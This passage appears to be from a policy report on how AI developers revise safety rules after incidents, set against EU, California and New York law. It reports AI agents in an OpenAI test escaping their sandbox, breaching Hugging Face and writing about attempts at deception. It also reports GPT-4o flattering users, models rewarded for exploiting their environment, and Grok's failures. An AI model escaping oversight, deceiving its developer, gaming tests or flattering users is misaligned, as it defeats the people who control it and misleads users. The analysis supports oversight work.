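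Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, called for "radical transparency". He asked OpenAI to release the details of the attack for others to study and to provide $100 million of computing power for cyber defence, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*.

The August documents answered many of the technical questions, with a detailed timeline, excerpts from the agents' reasoning, and an admission that training had sometimes rewarded models for exploiting their environment. They give much less information about the people involved. The technical report covers the advice of 27 June in one sentence. The shorter post covers the May observation and the July outage but leaves out the June alert, which staff had traced to a running test that they let continue.

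The technical report says the early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", while the post says they "should have". Only the post's wording admits fault. Axios and The Next Web both quoted the "could have" wording.

OpenAI said that the technical report focused on technical lessons and that it was still reviewing how it responds to alignment incidents. METR and Redwood Research independently investigated the models' behaviour, which left the question of why staff did not stop the run mainly to OpenAI itself.

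OpenAI had some reason to be careful about what it published. Axios reported that Alabama's attorney general had subpoenaed OpenAI and that other states had asked it to preserve documents. A company under investigation may not want to publish its employees' reasoning, and naming individuals could make the next person on call less willing to speak openly. OpenAI could still publish the instructions its on-call staff had at the time, without naming anyone. If those instructions allowed the run to continue, the rule was at fault, but if they required a stop, OpenAI would need to explain why nobody followed them.

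It is also unclear who was responsible for assessing catastrophic risks during these weeks. The *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July. OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). Nothing published so far connects the reported disbanding to the decisions about the tests.

The revision of the Preparedness Framework would be the natural place to settle these matters. OpenAI announced on 18 August that it would "evolve" the framework to bring its monitoring, alignment and security safeguards together across training and deployment, and that it intended to involve outside organisations. It does not appear to have published the new version by early December, and it was still using the old High and Critical categories when it released GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

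In the meantime, the rules OpenAI has made since the breach are spread across blog posts, an incident report and guidelines that it expects to keep changing. Outsiders can't easily tell which rules are binding, who may grant an exception, or whether OpenAI would announce dropping a rule. The revised framework would fill the gap that let the June run continue if it made any unauthorised crossing of a test boundary a stop threshold, whatever the model's measured capability, and named the person who may approve a restart.

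## How is a policy revised after an incident?

After an incident, a company should contain the harm, find out why its rules allowed it, change those rules, and later check whether the change works. Companies often do the early steps quickly and neglect the last one. OpenAI, xAI and the driverless taxi company Waymo each announced changes after a public failure. OpenAI's own measurements suggest that its fix largely worked, but xAI and Waymo had more failures after their changes.

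### The revision cycle

Suppose an AI agent that pays a company's invoices sends $120,000 to a fraudster, because a forged email told it that a supplier had changed banks. A full revision has nine steps:

1. Contain the harm. Staff suspend the agent's payments and ask the bank to recall the money.
2. Preserve the evidence. They copy the agent's logs, instructions, permissions and model version before anyone repairs anything, because a repair can overwrite them.
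3. Reconstruct events. They write a timeline that covers people as well as software, including who saw a warning and what they did about it.
4. Find the causes. The agent believed a forged email, but the company also had no rule that a person must confirm new bank details.
5. Choose corrective actions. Telling staff to be more careful would leave the route open. Requiring a phone call to the supplier would close it.
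6. Amend the policy. The new rule becomes a stop threshold: the agent stops paying a supplier whose bank details have changed until someone has made the call.
7. Approve the amendment. Somebody other than the manager who runs payments signs it off.
8. Publish a change log that records the old rule, the new rule and the reason for the change.
9. Test the change. A few weeks later, staff send the agent forged emails and count how many payments go through.

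The agent can go back to work before the company has finished all nine steps, provided that someone has shown it meets the restart condition. The later steps are most likely to lapse after the restart, because the pressure to finish them is gone.

Research in other industries points to the same weakness. Drupsteen, Groeneweg and Zwetsloot (2013), in *Critical Steps in Learning From Incidents*, used a survey and three case studies in the Netherlands to identify where organisations fail to learn from accidents. They found that organisations missed opportunities especially at the evaluation stage, when they should have checked what their actions had achieved.

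### What ISO/IEC 42001 and OpenAI's framework require

ISO/IEC 42001, the management standard for organisations that provide or use AI, covers much of this cycle in clause 10.2, on corrective action. The clause applies when an organisation finds a "nonconformity", a failure to meet a requirement of the standard or of the organisation's own system. The organisation must control and correct the problem and deal with the consequences. It must then consider whether to remove the cause, which involves identifying the cause and checking whether similar failures exist or could occur elsewhere. It must carry out any action needed, review whether the action worked, and change its management system if necessary. It must also keep records of the failure, the actions and the results.

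The clause is stronger than many companies' own rules because it requires a review of whether the fix worked, but it has two gaps. First, it applies only to nonconformities, and an incident is not always a nonconformity. If OpenAI's instructions allowed its on-call staff to let the June 2026 test run continue, for example, nobody broke a requirement, and the clauses on continual improvement and repeated risk assessment would have to prompt the revision instead. Second, the standard calls for corrective action in proportion to the effects of the failure. A near miss has hardly any effects, so an organisation could justify a weak response to an event that nearly caused a disaster.

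OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, which it wrote to meet legal requirements, separates the response to an incident from changes to the framework. After an incident, OpenAI investigates the root cause, scope and impact, then works towards longer-term solutions. It "may also conduct a retrospective if needed", so this review, in which staff would record lessons and unfinished work, is optional.

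The Safety Advisory Group, the heads of safety systems and preparedness, the chief information security officer and the general counsel are among those who can propose changes to OpenAI's framework. The legal department runs the process and decides which updates the company needs. OpenAI publishes a change log explaining its reasons within 30 days of a material update. It also assesses the whole framework at least once every 12 months, considering new laws, new capabilities and incidents affecting the industry. If it finds that it has broken its commitments under the EU's code of practice, it must write a plan to remedy the breach.

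This process does not clearly make one of OpenAI's own incidents a reason to reassess the framework before the yearly assessment is due. Under METR's template for developers, by contrast, a company reassesses its framework whenever a serious incident or near miss suggests that the risk from one of its models is unacceptable, even if the event involved another company's similar model. The functions responsible for risk oversight and assurance must approve the update, and the change log must describe how and why the framework changed. Including near misses matters most, because they are more common than disasters and a company can learn from them before anyone is hurt.

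### The flattering GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update that made GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving. That night the company changed the system prompt (the standing instructions a developer gives a model), and on Monday it began to restore the previous version of the model. The rollback took about 24 hours because the company wanted to avoid causing new faults. A developer may therefore need a day to withdraw a model completely, even with a safe version ready.

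OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined changes that had looked beneficial individually. One of them rewarded the model for responses that users had marked with a thumbs-up. People sometimes prefer to be agreed with, and the new reward weakened the main one, which had been holding flattery in check. Georgetown Law's *AI Sycophancy & OpenAI* quotes other explanations that OpenAI staff gave in public. A model designer pointed to the system prompt, and a head of model behaviour said the company had not used the feedback with enough nuance. These explanations may all be true, but each suggests a different fix.

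OpenAI launched the update because its automated tests looked good and the small group of users who tried it liked it, even though some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off. The company later called this the wrong decision. Its launch process had no test for flattery, although its written principles for model behaviour discouraged flattery. Tests that could block a launch mostly concerned harm by malicious users, and OpenAI used its tests for deception and false statements mainly to track progress.

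OpenAI changed that rule and promised to treat deception, unreliability, false statements and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even when the only evidence was a rough measurement or testers' opinions and the user trials looked good. It also added tests for flattery and promised to announce even subtle updates, along with their known limitations.

Three months later, OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) compared the new standard model with the latest GPT-4o on a fixed set of conversations scored for flattery. GPT-4o scored 0.145 and the new model 0.052, about 64% lower. OpenAI had used a flattery score as a reward in training GPT-5, so the model may have learned to get good scores rather than to flatter less. Early measurements from real conversations are more convincing, with flattery 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying users. These comparisons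 used a version of GPT-4o that was still in service, not the one OpenAI had withdrawn, so they show improvement beyond what the rollback achieved.

In October 2025 OpenAI looked for failures similar to the original fault, as ISO/IEC 42001 requires. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* reports that the company worked with more than 170 mental health experts on how ChatGPT responds to people in distress, and reduced responses that fell short of its standards by 65% to 80%. The company also created tests for emotional reliance on the model.

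The launch rule faced a harder test in September 2026, when OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra because of the model's behaviour. The cancellation came 17 months after the promise, but it may have been due mostly to the stricter alignment requirements of August 2026.

OpenAI could also repeat the original mistake under the 2025 rule, because it promised to give testers' opinions more weight but didn't say how much, or who could insist on a delay. A company could settle this by letting any two expert testers postpone a launch for 48 hours while others look for the cause of their concern.

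### Grok's repeated failures

xAI made changes after each of several failures by Grok, its chatbot on the social network X, but further failures followed, most of them by a different route.

In February 2025, users found that Grok's system prompt told it to ignore sources that accused Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. One of xAI's founders said the change was made by an employee who had recently joined from OpenAI and had not absorbed xAI's culture. On 14 May, somebody changed the prompt again, and Grok began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions. xAI called the change unauthorised and said it had bypassed the company's review process. It promised to publish Grok's system prompts, prevent employees from changing them without review, and set up a team to monitor Grok's answers 24 hours a day.

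In July, Grok praised Adolf Hitler and posted antisemitic remarks. This time the cause was xAI's own update. The company said outdated instructions, active for 16 hours, had made Grok imitate the posts it was replying to, including extremist ones. xAI removed the instructions, restructured the system and published a new prompt. It had designed the May rule to catch a rogue employee, so the rule offered little protection against a bad change the company made deliberately. If the monitoring team was already working, it was also slow to end the problem.

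Around the new year, Grok's image tool produced sexualised pictures of real women and of children at users' request. On 9 January 2026, X limited image generation through Grok's account to paying subscribers. Fewer people could then make such pictures, but the pictures were no less harmful. Within a week, X announced that Grok would no longer edit images of real people to put them in revealing clothing, whether or not the user paid. Reuters reporters then tested Grok and reported in February that it still often produced sexualised images, even when they told it the person had not consented.

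The February and May failures both came from an edited system prompt, while the July and new-year failures had other technical causes. xAI fixed the prompt, then the code, then the image tool. A broader corrective action would have required xAI to test any change or new feature on hostile requests before release, and to have it switch off automatically if harmful output exceeded a set rate. The numerical thresholds in xAI's 2025 framework could not have served this purpose, because they covered restricted scientific questions and lying under pressure.

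### Waymo and the school buses

In the United States, drivers must generally stop when a school bus flashes its red lights and extends its stop sign, because children may be crossing. In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars repeatedly failed to stop. The federal road safety regulator, NHTSA, opened an investigation in October after a video showed a Waymo car driving round a stopped bus in Atlanta.

The fullest evidence came from the school district in Austin, Texas, whose buses carry cameras that record passing vehicles. The district counted 19 violations between the start of the school year and 20 November. Five happened in November, after Waymo had told the district about software changes meant to solve the problem. The district asked Waymo to stop operating while buses were picking up and dropping off children until it could show that its cars obeyed the law, but Waymo declined.

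In December, Waymo filed a voluntary recall of 3,067 vehicles. In a software recall, the company formally acknowledges a safety defect and corrects the software, and owners don't have to return anything. Waymo had already installed its latest correction by 17 November. The district kept recording violations after that date and after the recall. In January 2026, the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents independently of the regulator, opened its own inquiry.

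Waymo reported no injuries from these violations and argued that its cars have far fewer serious crashes than human drivers. That is a reasonable argument against shutting down the whole service, but a weaker one against the district's request, which covered one city for part of each school day and included a restart condition. The recall changed how the cars drove, but it did not specify how many further violations would lead Waymo to suspend service near school buses.

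Such a number would have been easy to choose, because the failure was frequent enough to measure. Nineteen violations in about 13 weeks is roughly 1.5 a week. If a software change had no effect, the chance of seeing no violations in the next *t* weeks would be:

e^(−1.5*t*), which falls to 5% when *t* = 2

Two ordinary school weeks without a violation would therefore have been fair evidence of improvement, if traffic stayed the same and the cameras recorded every violation. Waymo could have suspended service during those hours, tested the new software on a closed course, and then resumed on the condition that it would suspend service again after a single violation in the first two weeks.

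By the same calculation, if a failure happens about once a year, companies would need three years without one to be equally confident. They can't wait that long to see whether it recurs, so they have to recreate the conditions that caused it, as in the test with forged emails.

Outsiders could tell that Waymo's correction was incomplete because the school district collected its own evidence with cameras. Nobody outside OpenAI can count flattering replies in private conversations, so the public has to rely on the company's figures.

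### Why a fix can miss the cause

Grok's history is an example of fixing only the last incident, a mistake older industries have also made. After the space shuttle *Challenger* broke up in 1986, NASA redesigned the booster joint that had failed. *Columbia* broke up in 2003 because a piece of foam had struck its wing during launch. The new joint could not correct a cause that the board investigating *Columbia* found in both accidents: managers had come to accept a known defect because earlier flights had survived it.

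An investigator can guard against this by asking what else the same weakness would allow. The forged email exploited the fact that the invoice agent acts on unverified messages. A rule about bank details would not stop a forged email that asked the agent to approve a fake supplier.

Blaming an individual ends an investigation too early. If one employee can change what a chatbot tells millions of people, the company needs a control that works whoever that employee is. xAI attributed the February change to a newcomer's attitude, and three months later someone, possibly the same person, was able to make a similar change.

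Blame also discourages people from reporting. American aviation has dealt with this since 1976 by letting pilots and others report mistakes to NASA in confidence. The aviation regulator generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reports it within ten days. The scheme excludes crimes and accidents. AI companies could offer staff similar protection for reporting near misses in testing, which colleagues may never discover otherwise.

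Even a thorough investigation can end in a weak remedy. *Our current approach to root cause analysis* (Kellogg et al., 2017) reviewed 302 investigations conducted over eight years at an American academic medical institution. Of the 731 solutions proposed, 20% were training and 15% reinforced an existing policy. Several types of accident recurred despite repeated investigations. Training and reminders are cheap and uncontroversial, but they depend on people remembering them when tired or rushed. A control built into the system, such as one that prevents an agent from paying an unconfirmed account, works without anyone having to remember it.

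### Do revisions tighten the rules or loosen them?

An incident is supposed to make rules stricter, but companies also revise rules for other reasons, including when the rules become inconvenient. Anthropic keeps the most detailed public record of such changes. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) ends with a log of every version since 2023, including five that took effect between February and July 2026. The table sorts the main changes since 2024 by direction.

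| Version | Stricter | Looser |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 (October 2024) | New threshold for automated AI research; more internal and outside criticism | Full testing every six months instead of three; ability to copy itself no longer triggers stronger safeguards automatically |
| 2.1 (March 2025) | New threshold for helping state weapons programmes | No duty to define the next level's tests in advance |
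| 2.2 (May 2025) | None | Security standard excludes sophisticated insiders |
| 3.0 (February 2026) | Risk Reports and public safety goals | Promise to pause dropped; future security requirements become recommendations |
| 3.2 (April 2026) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust can demand outside reviews and must approve reviewers | None |
| 3.4 (July 2026) | Must disclose that it has redacted a report | Complete reports go to at least 200 staff instead of all with regular clearance; reports may describe the position up to 30 days earlier |

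Versions 3.1 and 3.3 are missing because they mainly reworded thresholds, and the log doesn't show whether the new wording covers more models or fewer. Some of the other classifications are also debatable. For example, a six-month interval could produce better tests than a rushed three-month one.

Since March 2025, Anthropic has mostly loosened the rules on what it must do about a dangerous model and tightened those on what it must disclose and who reviews it. Other developers have both loosened and tightened their rules. OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion as a severe risk in April 2025, and Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation that September. These examples are not a count across the industry, but they show that revisions do not consistently make the rules stricter.

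Anthropic's first review of its own compliance shows how a breach can lead to a looser rule. In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed four ways it had fallen short of its policy. It had finished one round of tests three days late, so it doubled the permitted interval to six months. It had replaced some specified tests without updating the policy, so it clarified the policy. It had not shown that models were as far below a threshold as the policy required, so it revised the policy to reflect that nobody could measure that distance confidently. In the fourth case, testers had omitted basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. This was the only case in which Anthropic mainly changed its practice, by tracking the omissions.

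Anthropic judged that none of these lapses had posed more than a minimal risk, and it deserves credit for disclosing them. A rule that nobody can follow should change, but a three-day delay is a weak reason to allow three more months. If a company responds to most breaches by adjusting the rule, its policy will end up describing its existing practice.

The timing of a revision also helps readers judge it. Anthropic narrowed its security standard in May 2025, eight days before it released the first model that had to meet it. In its log, the company explained that criminals were more likely to get dangerous help by tricking a released model than by stealing its weights, and that few employees could steal them anyway. That may be right, but the entry doesn't mention the coming release, so readers have to compare the dates to see that the company relaxed the rule just before it applied.

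Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, points out in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic could always revise the policy. This does not help an outsider judge whether a particular change was justified.

### What a change log leaves out

Anthropic's log records when a rule changed and often why. In the July 2026 entry, Anthropic explains at length that it had found its threshold for automated research hard to define. In the entry for version 3.0, by far the largest revision, it describes the change as a comprehensive rewrite and links to an explanation elsewhere. Anthropic has published a "redline", a copy with every change marked, for each of the smaller 2026 versions, but it lists none for 3.0, so Williams and Freund had to compare the texts themselves. They found that Anthropic had removed nuclear and radiological risks and references to cyber operations, without giving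 a reason in the new policy.

Summaries can also be selective. In 2023, Anthropic promised to define its fourth safety level by the time it reached the third. It dropped the promise in March 2025 and recorded this in the policy's log. The shorter summary on its website includes the new commitment to reconsider all thresholds after each upgrade, but not the promise this replaced. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* criticised the company for this when Anthropic released its first model under the third level. Obsolete later corrected the article to note that a linked redline discussed the change. Anthropic replied that it has a defined process for updates, including Board approval. The company had disclosed the change, but most people who relied on the summary would have missed it.

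None of the five entries for 2026 mentions an incident, so readers can't tell whether a failure led to any of these changes. Anthropic issued no new version of its policy between 8 July and 2 December, although in that period it disclosed that its models, like OpenAI's, had broken into real systems during testing. It may have changed its testing procedures in other documents.

Anthropic handles its safety goals better, because its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* preserves the original wording and target date of each goal it has completed or significantly changed. One goal, set in February 2026, was to build an internal method of finding ways round its filters that would match everything outside testers had found. Anthropic marked it complete in October, almost three months early, and described the comparison behind that judgement. Readers can check the result against the original promise.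 The August 2026 Risk Report also lists the policy changes since the previous report near the front, where people interested in risk will see them.

A useful entry for a changed stop threshold would show the old and new wording side by side, state whether the rule became stricter or looser, and name the incident or test result that prompted the change. It would also name who approved the change, list any model due to reach the threshold in the next six months, and set a date for testing whether the new rule works. For the invoice agent, this would fit in a paragraph. A developer would find the list of models most uncomfortable to publish, but it would also be the most useful part for spotting a rule that the company had loosened just before it would have applied.

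## When does the law require a stop, a report or a revised policy?

As of December 2026, the main American AI laws set no level of capability or risk at which a developer must stop work on a model. California requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report certain disasters. The European Union goes further, but it has postponed its clearest stop requirements to December 2027 or later. When OpenAI's test agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, most of these rules either did not clearly cover an unreleased model or required no report because nobody was hurt.

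The table lists the main duties and shows whether they apply yet. A "provider" in EU law is whoever develops an AI system or model and puts it on the market under their own name.

| Event | Duty | Deadline | Recipient | In force in early December 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU: a high-risk system breaks the AI Act | Provider corrects, withdraws, disables or recalls it | Immediately | Distributors and deployers; authorities if it endangers people | No, from December 2027 or August 2028 |
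| EU: normal use of a high-risk system may endanger people | Deployer suspends use and reports | Without undue delay | Provider or distributor, and the national authority | No, same dates |
| EU: serious incident with a high-risk system | Provider reports; deployer tells the provider first | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure | National authority | No, same dates in practice |
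| EU: serious incident with one of the most capable general-purpose models | Provider reports | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the Code of Practice | The EU's AI Office | Yes |
| EU: risk from such a model is unacceptable | Code signatory does not proceed | Before proceeding | None | Yes, for signatories |
| California: critical safety incident | Developer reports | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Office of Emergency Services; for the 24-hour report, a suitable authority such as the police | Yes |
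| California: material change to a framework | Large developer publishes the new text and its reasons | 30 days | The public | Yes |
| California: assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use | Large developer sends a summary | Every three months, or another agreed schedule | Office of Emergency Services | Yes |
| New York: critical safety incident | Developer reports | 72 hours | Office in the state's financial regulator | No, from 1 January 2027 |
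| US agencies: high-impact AI lacks the required protections | Agency stops using it | April 2026 for existing uses | None; waivers go to the White House budget office | Yes |

### High-risk systems in the European Union

The heaviest duties in the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, apply to "high-risk" systems. These include AI for hiring, credit scoring and policing, and safety components in products such as machinery. A provider with reason to think its high-risk system breaks the Act must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it.

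Deployers have their own duty to suspend a system's use and inform the provider and the authorities if they have reason to think that it may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights even when they follow the instructions. For example, an employer that notices its screening software has started to reject nearly every applicant over 50 would have to stop using it without waiting for proof of a fault or for the supplier to agree. This duty is a stop threshold based on reasonable suspicion rather than a measured level of harm.

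A "serious incident" is one that leads, directly or indirectly, to a death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The provider must investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action. It must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later inquiry into the causes.

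None of this applies yet. The original date was 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July, according to the law firm Cooley. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those embedded in products, according to the trade body Leaseurope. The incident-reporting rule is in a different chapter of the Act from the duties to correct and suspend, but it covers only high-risk systems, so in practice it will not apply until the same dates.

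Since 2 December 2026, the same amendment has also banned selling or using AI systems in the EU that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their explicit consent, according to AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator. In January, xAI decided for itself how to restrict Grok's image tool. A company whose product generated such images in the EU now would be breaking the law, even if its own framework allowed them.

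### The EU's rules for the most capable models

A separate part of the AI Act covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. Since August 2025, providers have had to assess and reduce these models' risks, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce those duties. It can request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and can fine the provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

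The Act leaves the details to a *Code of Practice*, which the Commission published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but signatories can use the Code to show that they comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole Code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

That chapter comes closest to setting a legal stop threshold for frontier models. Signatories may proceed with developing, releasing or using a model only if they have determined that its systemic risks are acceptable. If the risks are unacceptable, or soon will be, the signatory must first reduce them, which may mean withholding or recalling the model. To judge whether the risks are acceptable, the signatory must define measurable risk tiers in advance, including at least one that the model has not reached, and allow a safety margin.

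Under the Code, the company still chooses the tiers, which is also the main weakness of the Seoul commitments, but a regulator can examine the choice. Signatories must give the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, an unredacted copy of their framework within five business days of confirming it, and do the same after each update.

A signatory must make its first report within two days if its model was involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. It must then update the AI Office at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and send a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

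Signatories to the Code also commit to reassessing their frameworks at least once a year, and sooner if they have reason to believe the frameworks are no longer adequate. As in METR's template, one such reason is a serious incident or near miss that suggests an unacceptable risk. OpenAI's framework doesn't clearly provide for an early reassessment after an incident, but the company has promised one by signing the Code.

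### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and places most of its duties on "large" developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million.

California's SB 53 requires large developers to write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as a cyberattack the model carries out without human supervision. The framework must describe the company's thresholds for identifying dangerous capabilities, its safeguards, and what would lead it to update the document. The company must review the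 framework every year. The state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation.

SB 53 requires a stop only indirectly. If a company's framework commits it to withhold a model under certain conditions, releasing the model anyway may break the law. SB 53 does not itself require a company to withhold a model if its framework contains no such commitment.

The definition of a "critical safety incident" is narrow. It has four parts:

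- Theft of, tampering with or unauthorised access to a model's weights that results in death or bodily injury.
- Harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised.
- Loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury.
- A model's use of deception against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, if this demonstrates materially greater catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to elicit the behaviour.

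Summaries of the law differ on the third part. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* adds "major property damage", which the statute does not include there. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) describes this part correctly. The difference matters for any cyberattack that damages only computers.

An analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee shows that the legislature narrowed the bill through amendments. These limited several types of incident to those that actually result in harm, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and exempted false statements made reasonably and in good faith.

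New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 and signed amendments in March 2026 that aligned it with California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Large developers will have to implement, publish and follow a framework, according to another law firm, Davis Polk. The main difference for incidents is the reporting deadline, which *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* gives as 72 hours in New York and 15 days in California.

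### Federal agencies, the White House and state law

Federal agencies must safely stop using "high-impact" AI if they haven't put minimum practices in place for it. This rule comes from Memorandum M-25-21, which the White House budget office issued in April 2025. AI is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. Agencies had a year to adopt the practices, which include testing before use, an impact assessment, continued monitoring, human oversight and a way for people to appeal.

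The memo puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to keep using an AI system. A benefits office that can't show it has tested its fraud detector must switch it off, even if nobody has found a mistake. But the exception is wide, because an agency's chief AI officer can waive a required practice in writing if following it would increase the overall risk or create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations. The memo does not bind private developers.

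The federal government has relied on promises from developers. The White House Accord of 29 September 2026 set out four commitments without dates. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the timetable that the six signatories later agreed to. By 31 December, SpaceX (for xAI), Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic are to form internal teams to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a roadmap for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, they are to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and they aim to have held a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

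Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing, so a company could meet every date without an auditor having examined any model. The timetable also includes no condition that would require anything to stop.

The federal government may yet remove the state duties. President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws in December 2025, but only Congress or a court can override a state statute. *The Great American AI Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), a bipartisan draft bill from June 2026, would override for three years state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. Nobody has formally introduced it, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules*, so SB 53 remains in force and New York's law is still due to begin in January.

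### Which duties reached the Hugging Face breach?

The main model in the breach was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release, and it was running in an internal test. Some of California's duties cover such models, but the duty to report an incident probably didn't cover this one.

*California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that California officials said the breach did not meet SB 53's threshold for reporting. Nobody died or suffered bodily injury, so the parts of the law's definition of a reportable incident that cover stolen weights and loss of control did not apply. The damage was also far smaller than any catastrophe the law describes.

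It is harder to tell whether the deception clause applies. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the law expressly excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. That reading may be too broad, because the exclusion covers tests designed to elicit deception of the developer, and ExploitGym was designed to elicit attacks on assigned targets. The agents had also written about their attempts at deception. But the clause also requires a material increase in catastrophic risk, which one intrusion might not demonstrate.

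SB 53's other duties do apply to a company's internal use of models. The framework must cover models that only employees use, including the risk that a model evades internal oversight (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). OpenAI also had to send the state a summary of any assessment it made of catastrophic risk from internal use. However, the required safeguard review applies only before a company uses a model "extensively" internally, and a developer could argue that testing a prototype is not extensive use. The summaries are confidential, so the public can't tell whether any from OpenAI mentioned agents that left their test environment.

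In the EU, the high-risk rules would not have applied even without the delay, because the prototype wasn't part of a product for any of the listed uses. The rules for general-purpose models are harder to apply. The AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, but under the Commission's guidance, the duties for models with systemic risk last for the model's whole life, starting with its main training run. These positions are compatible for a model intended for release, since the provider has to manage its risks from the start. They leave a gap for a model that will never be released, unless the company relies on it to provide a product or service to others.

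OpenAI said in its first disclosure, according to KQED, that GPT-5.6 Sol had taken part in the attack alongside a "more capable pre-release model". EU duties apply more clearly to a model on the European market than to a prototype. If Sol was on that market and its part in the attack counted as a serious cybersecurity breach, the Code gave OpenAI five days to report it after learning of the model's involvement. OpenAI identified the link on 20 July, so the deadline would have been 25 July. The company told Bloomberg that it had communicated with law enforcement and other government authorities.

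A faster deadline for reporting the breach itself would have changed little, because OpenAI publicly disclosed its role on 21 July. The earlier warnings matter more. On 5 July, OpenAI's responders discovered that agents had taken control of a system outside their assigned task. If the law had required a report whenever this happened, the duty to report would have arisen before the agents entered Hugging Face on 11 July.

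| Deadline | Report due after the 5 July discovery | Before the agents entered Hugging Face? |
|---|---|---|
| 72 hours (New York) | 8 July | Yes, by three days |
| 5 days (EU Code, cybersecurity) | 10 July | Yes, by one day |
| 15 days (California) | 20 July | No, nine days after |

Even the 72-hour report would have helped only if an official had read it immediately and had the power to act on it. SB 53 gives the Office of Emergency Services no power to halt a test. To prevent a breach like this one, a law would have to cover near misses inside the company, set a deadline of days rather than weeks, and either require a stop or let someone order one.

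California is considering all of these. OpenAI opposed SB 53 before it passed, but asked the state to strengthen it after the breach (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). In November, a report the governor had commissioned recommended wider incident reporting, tested procedures for shutting models down, and state authority to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency (Governor of California, 2026, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*). Lawmakers would have to pass these recommendations. Two related bills have become law. SB 813 sets up a framework for independent organisations that verify AI safety, and AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors.

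### What older laws can do

California is using laws that aren't specific to AI. In mid-November 2026, its attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the breach and other incidents. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites state laws on unfair competition and public nuisance in its heading. It alleges that OpenAI misled the public about how closely it controlled its tests, broke its own internal policies, and kept testing despite evidence that its safeguards were inadequate. It also states that OpenAI admitted to losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing.

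A court has not yet decided these allegations. But both laws can apply even if nobody died and OpenAI never released the model. A court could also issue an injunction ordering the company to stop a dangerous practice, which no official can do under SB 53. Fifteen other state attorneys general had already told OpenAI in an August letter that it might have violated state and federal law, including consumer protection law, according to MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026).

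Lawsuits are a slow substitute for a stop rule. California filed its case four months after the breach, accusing OpenAI of withholding information that investigators had demanded. Under a reporting duty, investigators would have received at least some of that information without a subpoena.

### Does a duty to follow one's own policy make policies vaguer?

A law that punishes companies for breaking their own policies gives them a reason to write vague policies that are hard to break. Suppose two developers each find that testers get past their safeguards in 8% of attempts. The first had published a limit of 5%, and the second had promised "appropriate" safeguards. If both release their models, the first has plainly broken its framework and may owe a penalty, while the second can argue that 8% was appropriate. The developer with the more careful policy faces the greater legal risk, so its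 lawyers have a reason to recommend vaguer wording in the next version.

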